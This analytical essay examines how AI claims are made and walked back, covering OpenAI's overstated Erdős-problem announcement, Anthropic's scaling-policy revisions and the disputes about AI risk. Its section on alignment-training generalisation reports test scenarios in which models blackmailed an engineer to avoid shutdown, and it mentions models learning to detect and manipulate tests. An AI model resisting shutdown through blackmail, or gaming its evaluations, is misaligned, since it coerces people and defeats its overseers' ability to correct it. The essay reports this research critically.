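In October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University was looking through the list of Erdős problems and thought that problem 339 seemed too easy to be open. He asked ChatGPT, which directed him to a published solution (Howlett, 2026, *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math*). Sawhney then contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had joined OpenAI, and they used ChatGPT to find existing solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

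OpenAI's researchers at first described this accurately. eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) gives the sequence. On about 12 October, Sébastien Bubeck wrote that GPT-5, then the company's latest model, was "superhuman at literature search". He joked that it had "solved" problem 339 by finding that somebody had solved it 20 years earlier. Sellke then described ten problems as "listed as open", which was also accurate.

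Then Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all had been "open for decades". Bubeck had also dropped his earlier caution. Marcus says in *Erdosgate* that 100,000 people saw one of Bubeck's posts that Friday, and that readers took it to mean GPT-5 had solved the problems itself.

Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) quotes his explanation that GPT-5 had found papers he hadn't known about, which already contained the solutions. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the rival lab Google DeepMind and its chief executive at the time, called the episode "embarrassing". The Decoder misquoted Bloom as complaining of a "dramatic misinterpretation", a small slip that moves the blame from OpenAI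 to its readers.

### Retraction or retreat?

"Found solutions" looks like a Troll's truism. You can find a solution by working it out or by looking it up, and the first would impress a mathematician much more. If the posts had contained only those two words, OpenAI could have said that people had assumed the more impressive meaning.

Weil's post has no such defence, because he also called the problems "previously unsolved". They had already been solved, in some cases many years before, so his sentence was false whichever way a reader took "found". It would be true only if "unsolved" had the special sense that "open" has on Bloom's website, which almost none of his readers could have known about. Sellke had made the more modest claim by writing "listed as open". That qualification was missing from Weil's post, and the press played no part in its loss.

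Weil deleted the post, and OpenAI staff who had amplified it apologised. I count this as a retraction because the apologies openly gave up the claim and because news coverage probably spread the correction at least as widely as the original. In a retreat, Weil might have left the post up and replied to Bloom that GPT-5 had indeed found solutions.

Bubeck's case is harder to judge. He also deleted his post, but he said people had misunderstood him, and Marcus says he knows nobody who believed that. Bubeck's earlier joke about problem 339 is evidence on both sides. If he had wanted to pass off a literature search as a discovery, he would hardly have told everyone a few days earlier that it was a literature search. But as The Decoder points out, he knew exactly what GPT-5 had done and used the ambiguous phrase anyway.

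A few days later Bubeck posted a long explanation, which Marcus added to his article. Bubeck wrote that his posts had caused "a lot of unnecessary confusion" and that his excitement was "not about AIs discovering new results on their own" but about help with navigating existing knowledge. He never admitted making the bold claim, so by his own account this was a clarification. But it had the effect of a retraction, because readers could no longer rely on that claim.

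OpenAI did not go back to the bold claim without new support, so the episode fails the remaining test for a motte-and-bailey. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck and 13 co-authors, 2025), published that November, reported four new mathematical results that the human authors had carefully checked, and called them "modest in scope". The company was again saying that its model could settle unsolved problems, but this time it had evidence. Its announcement of the paper also listed literature review and novel proofs as separate things that GPT-5 had helped with; blurring the two had caused the earlier trouble.

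The episode was embarrassing, but it was not a motte-and-bailey, because the false claim was retracted fairly promptly, though one participant never quite admitted the mistake.

### What AI has proved since

By February 2026, AI tools had helped change the status of about 100 Erdős problems to solved. Howlett reported that most of this was literature search like Sawhney's, but that in at least two cases a model had produced an original proof of an unsolved problem with little human help. According to Physics World, an amateur mathematician named Liam Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of a problem that spring, and the model returned a solution. Mathematicians had failed to solve the problem for 60 years.

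A much bigger result followed on 20 May. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when a given number of points are placed on a flat surface. Mathematicians had come to believe that square grids were essentially the best arrangement. An internal OpenAI model disproved this with an infinite family of arrangements that have more such pairs, by a factor that grows as a fixed power of the number of points. OpenAI had outside mathematicians check the proof and write a companion paper explaining it. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) calls it the first historically significant proof from an AI model.

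Bubeck was more restrained about it than he had been in October. He said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge published a counterexample, found with Claude Fable 5, to the three-dimensional case of the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when one polynomial map can be undone by another. On 1 August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), a set of results that included solutions to three more Erdős problems. These came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. As SiliconANGLE (2026) noted, this removes the need to trust the model, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem.

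OpenAI released hundreds more results on 6 October with *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372, of which 63% are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so the model got some result on 9% of them and a full solution on about 6%. Three proofs had to be withdrawn within days and 14 needed repairs, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer consider normal for research at this level.

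The figure of 4,000 is as useful as the results. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not", so outsiders see how many problems an AI system solved but not how many it tried. To address this, Adamczewski and Bloom made a benchmark. Bloom, who had corrected Weil the year before, picked 68 of the hardest and most interesting conjectures from the 652 problems still open in August 2026. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with no human help and a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the four other models solved none.

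Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's October release. The claim "AI can solve the hardest Erdős problems" is therefore true, but the benchmark and the release imply very different success rates and costs.

On 20 November Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with Claude in 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collects the first reactions. In one of them, *Quanta* observed that Alpöge spent months guiding Claude with expert knowledge, whereas OpenAI got most of its October results from a single prompt. "AI proved the Riemann hypothesis" could describe either kind of work, so anyone who repeats it should say that an expert was closely involved.

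There was no such doubt about what Alpöge had proved. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked the proof within about a day. Experts had already vetted the hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The volunteers put that statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. They then ran the proof through several checkers, including some written by third parties in other programming languages.

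Nobody at OpenAI compared the statements before Weil's post in October 2025. The papers that GPT-5 found did contain solutions, but no one there had checked whether "open" on a website meant the same as "unsolved".

### What the speaker knew at the time

Weil's claim was about GPT-5 and ten particular problems, which other people had solved before GPT-5 existed. Within a year of his claim, OpenAI's models were solving unsolved Erdős problems by the dozen, but those later results don't vindicate it.

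Amodei's forecast and his October remark should also be judged separately. A forecast that comes true late deserves some credit for direction and less for timing. Greenblatt expected AI to reach 90% of Anthropic's code, on a reasonable definition, 9 to 15 months after the forecast, and the figures for spring 2026 are close to that. But in October 2025 Amodei was describing the present. An AI share of more than 80% of merged code in May 2026 is no evidence that 90% was "absolutely true" seven months earlier, when the best outside estimate was 50%.

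When a field moves this fast, a claim coming true is only weak evidence that the speaker had grounds for it. Suppose half of all bold claims about AI capabilities have proper support when made, and 95% of those come true within a year. Suppose 80% of the unsupported claims also come true within a year, because the technology improves. If a claim then comes true, the probability that it had proper support rises only from 50% to 0.475/0.875, or about 54%.

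The same standard applies to sceptics. In February 2026 Howlett wrote that AI was "still nowhere near being able to solve major open problems in math". The disproof of the unit-distance conjecture came three months later. Repeating the claim today would be a fault, but when he wrote it, it matched what mathematicians were telling him, and he also quoted several who expected rapid change.

So a critic should ask what evidence the speaker had when making the claim, and how hard the claim would have been to check. To check his, Amodei needed to ask his own company for a count of merged lines of code, while Weil only needed to open the papers that GPT-5 had found.

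## Safety claims: company commitments and alignment results

Weil could have checked his claim in an afternoon, but nobody can fully check a company's promise to stop until stopping becomes expensive. Anthropic made such a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy. It has published at least nine versions of the policy since September 2023, so a critic can compare the promise across versions.

### The promise to pause

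The first version, by Anthropic (2023), sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Each level pairs a set of dangerous abilities with the safeguards they require. An ASL-3 model, for example, would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to copy itself without human help. Before training such a model, Anthropic had to have security that criminals were unlikely to get past. Before releasing one, it had to have experts try and fail to get seriously dangerous help from the model.

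If Anthropic couldn't meet these requirements in time, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". In another passage, it committed to pause training before a model's abilities outstripped the security around it, so despite the "and/or", delaying a model's release would not always be enough. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

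The same document describes a framework that "will evolve over time", so the policy has two readings. The board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, and Anthropic had to publish each change before acting on it.

- Strong: Anthropic will stop if its safeguards are not ready.
- Weak: Anthropic will follow whatever version of the policy is in force, and may revise it.

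The strong reading would be false if Anthropic went ahead without the safeguards, even if it had changed the rules first. The weak reading would be false only if Anthropic broke the current version of the rules or changed them without following the proper procedure. Similarly, if a gym promises never to raise its fees but can change that promise with a month's notice, its members can rely only on getting the notice.

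The difference matters to anyone who relied on the promise. Suppose an observer in 2023 thought Anthropic was 90% likely to obey a pause rule that was still in force when needed, but only 50% likely to keep the rule until then. The observer would put the chance of a pause at 90% under the strong reading, but under the weak reading the policy itself supports only 45% (0.5 × 0.9).

Anthropic used the strong reading in public. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government's call for such policies, described the company's protocols as ones "we are unilaterally adopting" and called the commitment to pause perhaps their most notable aspect. The summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect that May, still presents the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Independent researchers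 understood it the same way. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that Anthropic "committed to pause the development and deployment process" if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

An early commenter on the LessWrong page *Anthropic's responsible scaling policy and long term benefit*, writing while OpenAI's equivalent policy was still in beta, called Anthropic's presentation of its policy misleading because the policy didn't strictly require a pause. The commenter also doubted that Anthropic would pause until it had sufficient safeguards. This challenges the bold claim, though there is no sign that Anthropic answered the objection.

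### What changed in February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The table compares the two versions.

| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
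| --- | --- | --- |
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause scaling, delay deployment, or both | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
| What counts as adequate | Listed measures for each level | A "strong argument" that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Plans for later models | Define each new level before training models at the level below | Publish a roadmap of goals that are "not hard commitments" |
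| What counts as a catastrophe | For example, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | The most severe potential harms, with no figure |
| Public reporting | Share test results where possible | A risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress into one. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would then delay as needed to contain the risk, for as long as it believed it had a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show that the risk is contained. Anthropic would then delay until it matched them. Neither promise applies if competitors are close and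 one of them can't show that it has contained the risk.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not make a strong argument that the risk was low, but passing was not enough to show that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved more slowly than the company hoped. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the requirements for later levels. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting models from the most capable state hackers, which describes the highest standard of security as "currently not possible".

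The first and third reasons don't justify dropping the pause by themselves. When the thresholds proved ambiguous, Anthropic put the safeguards in place anyway. And it had promised to pause precisely when it couldn't meet a requirement. The argument therefore depends on competition. If Anthropic paused while others continued, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive made the same point to TIME, saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

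The argument may be right, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023 and instead largely rejected it in the first version. In a footnote, the company warned of a "race to the bottom" and wrote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Anthropic would loosen its restrictions in response to a reckless competitor only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. Version 3.0 lets the company justify going ahead partly by comparing its models' risks with those of its rivals' models, although the board and the trust must approve if that comparison plays a major role.

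In its newsletter issue *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, described the "vicious cycle" that follows if every company adopts this reasoning: looser commitments speed up AI development, and the faster pace encourages companies to loosen their commitments further.

### Did Anthropic take the promise back openly?

Version 3.0 describes the previous policy as a commitment to make Anthropic's own models safe enough whatever its competitors did, and then gives that commitment up. This doesn't meet the tests for a retreat. To meet them, Anthropic would have had to answer its critics by defending only the weak reading, for example by saying that it had only ever promised to follow a policy it could change. Anthropic instead confirmed that the strong reading had been correct, so it can't fairly deny that reading later.

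I count this as a retraction. Anthropic published its reasons on the day the change took effect, and its executive defended the change to TIME without disputing what the pledge had been. The company also acted before the commitment forced it to stop, since by its own account the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". That is more honest than breaking the promise first and rewriting it afterwards, but it means nobody found out whether Anthropic would have kept the promise.

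The retraction has some weak points. Anthropic's announcement never uses the word "pause", so readers who remembered the pledge had to infer from phrases like "more realistic unilateral commitments" that Anthropic had dropped it. The announcement also concludes that the policy "was always planned to be a living document". That is true, and it follows an open account of the change. But if Anthropic had given only that answer to someone asking about the pause, it would have been retreating to the weak reading.

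Commenters on LessWrong's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* had a similar argument about an earlier essay on commitments of this type. One side pointed to its discussion of escape clauses. The other quoted its promise to delay "if needed" and thought it would be odd to assume an unstated exception for when other groups weren't delaying. The second view seems right as a general rule for reading promises, because an exception that would remove most of a promise's value should be stated next to the promise.

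The last test is whether Anthropic later went back to the strong reading. In September 2026 a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Anthropic defended itself by pointing to its scaling policy, "which sets out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards". That wording is the newspaper's, and it is literally true of version 3.0, which sets out two situations for delay, though most people would take it to mean that Anthropic will slow down when its safeguards are inadequate. Before calling this a return to the strong reading, a critic would need the spokesperson's full statement and the policy wording in force in September. Anthropic had revised the policy four times since version 3.0, most recently in July, according to the change log in its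 *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety and prominent supporters published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

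The claim that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" also has two readings. The weak reading is that Anthropic falls short of what building superintelligence safely would require, which may be true of every company trying to build it. The strong reading is that Anthropic is less safe than its rivals, so an investor or engineer who cares about safety should go elsewhere. Evidence that another company takes fewer precautions would count against the strong reading but not the weak one.

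The full text of the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) favours the weak reading. Its introduction says that "Anthropic and its rivals" are racing to build superintelligence, and that Anthropic is unique in presenting itself as a safety company. But the headline is the slogan, and most people will remember that better than the introduction.

Some of the signatories' own work counts against the strong reading. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison of leading developers, gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, but not to Anthropic. The institute's founder, its president and its head of government affairs all signed the statement. These positions are consistent, because a company can rank above others and still be unsafe. Mowshowitz (2026) had made the same distinction three weeks earlier in *Anthropic Versus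 Anthropic*, writing that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment".

A critic should check the statement's specific charges separately, since they differ in quality. One charge is that Anthropic "quietly weakened" its safety pledges. "Weakened" is accurate, since the company dropped a commitment. The title of Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) suggests that Anthropic was not alone. "Quietly" is a poor description of the February change, which came with a public explanation and press coverage.

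The word "quietly" better describes some smaller revisions. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define each level's tests before developing models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the people its ASL-3 security had to stop. The company recorded both changes in its change log and gave reasons. For instance, it argued that the misuse it feared was more likely to come from users bypassing a model's restrictions than from an employee stealing the model.

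The lobbying charge has two versions. The statement accuses Anthropic of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety's announcement accuses the company of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. A company could do either without doing the other. The signatories endorsed only the first version, so a critic shouldn't attribute the second to them. They include safety campaigners and people who want AI built as fast as possible, so they probably don't agree on what a safe company would look like.

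Another version of the complaint does not compare Anthropic with other companies, so showing that Anthropic is safer than xAI would not answer it. Nate Soares, who signed the statement and posts on LessWrong as So8res, makes this complaint in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He judges Anthropic by its leaders' own beliefs. They admit a sizeable chance that superintelligence would destroy humanity, and they justify building it by saying that they can race more safely than the competition. Soares is unsure whether that is moral, but he argues that anyone who takes on this responsibility has an even greater responsibility to do everything in their power to change the circumstances that make racing seem necessary.

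Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied to the November statement. Its closest answer came two months earlier, after Coxon's resignation, when it claimed "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". That claim compares Anthropic with other companies, whereas Coxon had made an absolute charge against both Anthropic and OpenAI. The same reply to the November statement would rebut the strong reading but not the weak one.

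There is no record of the critics retreating either. Nobody seems to have asked the Center for AI Safety which reading it means and received a more cautious answer. Asking which of Anthropic's rivals it considers safe would be a simple way to find out. If it considers none of them safe, the centre should say so whenever it uses the slogan, because an engineer choosing between Anthropic and xAI may otherwise draw the wrong conclusion.

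### Does alignment training generalise?

Companies also base safety claims on experiments. The bold reading of these claims usually extends a result from the situations researchers tested to the many they didn't. Two statements from Anthropic staff in 2026 seem to disagree about how far such results generalize.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of training a model to behave well, using fictional dilemmas in which models from several companies had sometimes behaved very badly in earlier tests. In one dilemma, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

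Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* gives the main figures. Before the training, the model resorted to blackmail 22% of the time in one test. Training it on examples of good responses reduced this to 15%. When the same responses also included the ethical reasoning behind them, the rate fell to 3%. (Clauday calls this a fourfold margin, but the reductions are 7 and 19 percentage points, which makes the second about 2.7 times as large.)

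More surprisingly, the model also improved when trained on examples that didn't resemble the test. In these, a user faces an ethical dilemma, such as whether to reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading someone's oversight, and the AI gives advice. Three million tokens (words or parts of words) of this material improved the model's behaviour as much as 85 million tokens of examples imitating the test. Learning to give advice had improved how the model behaved when it faced a dilemma itself. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training directly on cases like the test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits.

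In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey said efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Each finding has a narrow and a broad reading.

| | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
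| --- | --- | --- |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Some kinds of training carried over to situations unlike the training examples | Teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour makes it behave well everywhere |
| Lindsey | Many attempts to shape a model's character had only local effects | Alignment training doesn't generalise |

Only the broad readings conflict. If a laboratory tried 20 kinds of training and five carried over to new situations, Kutasov and colleagues could describe the five while Lindsey accurately described all 20. Their choice of cases probably explains much of the apparent disagreement. Anthropic's other post about the work, *Teaching Claude why*, aims to highlight techniques that the company found "surprisingly effective", and their success would not be surprising if most training carried over this well. The experiments also include an example of the problem Lindsey describes,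 since training on imitations of the test did little to improve results on the separate audits.

Kutasov and colleagues measured blackmail and a limited set of other behaviours, whereas Lindsey wrote about Claude's character in general. A model could stop blackmailing people in every fictional office scenario and still flatter users or overstate its results.

*Teaching Claude why* also contains a sentence that could easily be taken as a broader claim than the evidence supports. It reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test of fictional dilemmas, "that is, the models never engage in blackmail", whereas Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. "Never" here applies only to that test. By the earlier formula for runs without a failure, even 1,000 independent runs without blackmail would leave an upper limit of about 0.3% on the true rate under the tested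 conditions. Version 3.0 of the scaling policy warns that AI systems may become better at detecting tests and manipulating them.

It would also be wrong to say that teaching Claude the reasons for good behaviour cut blackmail from 96% to zero. The 96% was the worst result for one older model, and Anthropic may have changed a great deal between that model and Haiku 4.5. The controlled comparison went from 22% to 3%, which is still a large effect and is better evidence because only the training examples differed.

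So far this is a difference in scope between two groups at one company. It would become a motte-and-bailey if Anthropic told customers that it had taught Claude to behave well in general, answered doubts by citing the blackmail test, and then repeated the general claim. There is no record of Anthropic doing this, and it introduces the research modestly on its *Alignment Science Blog*, as a case study of "how well safety-training techniques generalize". Customers who heard only about the successes would still get too favourable an impression, so a company that cites *Teaching Claude Why* in a sales document should also mention Lindsey's assessment.

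### Safetywashing

Scores on a safety test can also improve for reasons other than safety work. Richard Ren and colleagues, including Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, examined this in *Safetywashing* (2024). The title refers to presenting general progress in AI as progress in safety. Their method had three steps.

1. They collected many language models' scores on ordinary capability benchmarks and reduced them to one number for each model, chosen to capture as much as possible of the difference between models.
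2. They calculated how closely that number tracked the models' scores on various safety benchmarks.
3. They treated a close match as a warning, because developers would then improve the safety score simply by building more capable models.

Scores on a test of moral judgement and on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, rose closely in line with capability, but scores on measures of social bias mostly did not. More capable models tended to score higher on a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, which is a worse result for safety.

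In an invented example, a company's old model scored 70 on an honesty test and its new one scores 80. The company announces that its safety research has made the model more honest. Across the industry, though, models as capable as the old one average 70, and models as capable as the new one average 79. Safety research can therefore account for about one point of the ten-point increase. The modest claim that the score went up is true, but the bold claim that safety research caused the increase is mostly false.

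A defender could answer that customers benefit from a more honest model whatever made it honest. This is a fair reply for someone deciding whether to use the new model. It doesn't support a company's argument that the score shows its safety research is keeping up with its models' abilities, because a company with no safety research would seem to be keeping up on such a benchmark too.

Kearns later found that a pooled measure of ability can largely reflect model size, which suggests that the single number in the first step may do the same. The warning would still hold, since making a model bigger isn't safety research either, but "tracks capability" might mean "tracks size". The blackmail results are harder to dismiss as safetywashing. Kutasov and colleagues compared versions of a model that differed in their alignment training, so greater general ability can't easily explain the fall from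 22% to 3%. Size can't easily explain the results either, since Opus 4, from Anthropic's line of large models, blackmailed people up to 96% of the time, while Haiku 4.5, from its line of small ones, had a perfect score.

### "Safety" as engineers use it

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to the way AI companies use the word "safety". In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), she and Sarah Myers West accuse AI developers and safety organisations of "safety revisionism", meaning that they replace the established methods and terms of safety engineering with poorly defined alternatives. Engineers who certify a nuclear plant or an aircraft have to show that the whole system, in its intended use, meets levels of risk that society has accepted. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies have instead set their own risk tolerances, partly by appealing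 to an arms race, and that AI systems in defence and critical infrastructure should have to meet the existing standards.

Anthropic's policy gives this criticism some support. The AI Safety Levels are named after the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms, which suggests a comparable precision. Anthropic described its levels as "modeled loosely" on biosafety and noted that the highest biosafety levels cover specific organisms that exist today, whereas the higher AI levels were for systems that nobody had built. The policy has since become less precise. Version 3.0 replaces the lists of required controls for future models with strong arguments, similar to the safety cases that engineers write. But Anthropic concedes in the same version that developers may disagree widely about what good risk assessment is, and its chief executive and another company official make the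 final decision in most cases.

Anthropic can reply that it can't quantify risk the way an aircraft manufacturer does, because nobody has failure statistics for a kind of system that has never existed. That is a good reason not to give a number, and also a reason to avoid words that lead people to assume there is one.

Khlaaf also objects to which harms Anthropic counts. Responding to the February revision in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she argues that Anthropic had always concentrated on future catastrophes and neglected harm from current AI, such as ordinary chatbot errors, and was now dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. Anthropic said openly in the first version of the policy that it covered only catastrophic risks, and assigned problems such as misinformation and bias to other work.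 But a hospital that buys a chatbot from a "safety company" may mainly want to know how often the chatbot gets a dose wrong, which a policy about disasters that kill thousands of people doesn't address.

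## Risk claims: warnings of catastrophe and dismissals of it

Anthropic designed its scaling policy around catastrophes that haven't happened, and people disagree about whether they will. Each side accuses the other of motte-and-bailey arguments. Sceptics complain that campaigners defend "AI could be dangerous" and then demand laws that only a much stronger claim would justify. Campaigners complain that sceptics defend a narrow fact about how language models work and then conclude that nobody needs to worry.

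### What a warning claims

A warning about AI can contain up to four claims.

1. AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. If somebody builds a certain kind of AI, it will cause a catastrophe.
3. A catastrophe will probably happen.
4. Governments should therefore adopt a particular policy.

Almost anyone can defend the first claim, which is equally true of engineered viruses. None of the others follows from the one before it.

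*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the second claim in its title. *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse* quotes the full thesis, which is that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like the present understanding of AI. Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms people at practically every mental task.

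The "if" makes the thesis look more cautious than it is, because the thesis rules out surviving by luck. But it isn't a prediction that anybody will build superintelligence, and it doesn't cover superintelligence built by very different methods. A reader can accept it almost completely and still think that catastrophe is less likely than not. The table compares two invented readers.

| | Convinced by the book | Doubtful about the book |
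| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that somebody builds superintelligence this way | 40% | 90% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 95% | 10% |
| Chance of catastrophe by this route | 38% | 9% |
| Reduction if a policy makes building it a quarter less likely | 9.5 points | 2.25 points |

The doubtful reader might still support the policy, because 2.25 percentage points is a lot when everyone's life is at stake. The convinced reader might oppose it, for example because they expect it to drive the work into secret military laboratories, where the 95% would become 99%. So the fourth claim depends on the policy's downsides and whether it would work, and the first three claims don't establish either.

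In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for skipped steps of this kind in 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found many bold claims with little support. They use the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's phrase "radical foreshortening of the conditional" for starting an argument with "if this happens" and soon treating it as something we have to deal with now.

The review can't settle whether the book or recent campaigns do this, because Bareis and colleagues searched for papers in September 2024 and left out books and blogs, where much of the debate takes place. They also go beyond their evidence when they conclude that attention should move from the worst possible outcomes to how societies use AI now. A badly argued case for a risk doesn't show that the risk is small, and a regulator would need to know how much harm this shift could do if the warnings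 turned out to be right.

### The Superintelligence Statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement that makes the fourth claim directly. *the perpetual technological cage*, a post by one of the signatories, reprints it. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. An introduction lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence to human extinction, but the signatories didn't have to say how likely they thought each one was.

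People could therefore sign for different reasons. One signatory explained in a post that they signed because, without a global consensus, everyone would share the risks of superintelligence but not the benefits. Someone could hold that view and still think extinction very unlikely.

Dean Ball, the lead writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, objected on X to the statement. He called it a prelude to demanding that "global governance institutions hold the exclusive monopoly over the technology". There was no consensus on that, so in his view the statement created "a false appearance of consensus" for a radical and dangerous policy.

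Ball puts the chance of superintelligence arriving within 20 years at 80% to 90%, according to a summary of his interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin. He worries about people gradually losing control, but thinks most proposals for governing AI are premature. He is closer to the doubtful reader in the table than to someone who thinks the subject is science fiction, and he disagrees with the campaigners mainly about the fourth claim.

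His charge is partly right. A worldwide prohibition needs an enforcer, and the statement doesn't specify one. Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that Ball also argued that any concrete version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". Many signatories would probably have hesitated to sign a statement that called for inspecting data centres in other countries.

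But a global monopoly isn't the only way to enforce a ban. Countries could each pass their own law and agree to inspect one another, as they do with some weapons, without any institution owning the technology. Ball also described what he expected the campaigners to do next, not a retreat and return that had already happened. The charge would be much stronger if an organiser later told a parliament that everyone who signed the statement supports an international monopoly. That would be "Motte, therefore Bailey" in Shackel's sense, because the signatures are evidence only that people accept the sentence they signed.

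### Saying the next step aloud

*Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse* takes Ball's worry seriously, although its author wants the campaigns to succeed. The post advises campaigners to state any larger aim openly. It says MIRI has mostly done so, since MIRI states that governments should be willing to go to war over illegal data centres. Many people find that policy alarming, but nobody who agrees with the book can complain that its authors hid it. The post adds that other groups haven't always been so frank.

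The post also says that people who agree with a simple statement but dislike where it might lead should give those who make it some slack, though not an unlimited amount. This seems fair, since campaigners can't control how others use their words, and hedge drift will remove some of their qualifications anyway.

One commenter thought "some mild motte-and-bailey" might be worth it to hold together a broad coalition of people who worry about AI for different reasons. For example, a television campaign could put "these people agree that nobody should build superintelligence" next to "a rogue superintelligence might kill us all", without using the audience's attention to explain that some of those people reject the second statement. The commenter opposed falsely stating that they all accept it.

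That line is in the wrong place. The campaign would arrange two true sentences so that viewers infer a third that its makers know is false, which is what "knowingly conveyed" means in the first of the five tests. If 1,000 people sign and only 500 of them fear extinction, a viewer of the advertisement will think twice as many signatories fear it as actually do. The commenter also concedes most of Ball's case by recommending what Ball accused the campaigners of doing.

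A better defence of coalition statements is that people often want the same law for different reasons. A trade union and a children's charity can both support a ban on night work for teenagers, and neither deceives anyone by leaving out its reasons. A coalition only has to describe its agreement accurately. It can say that a thousand people want a prohibition, and that half of them fear extinction if the organisers have asked and found this to be so. Another commenter argued that high standards of honesty also help in the long run, because they build trust that survives when circumstances change. This is especially important for a campaign that expects to make a series of difficult requests to governments.

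### An attack during a British safety test

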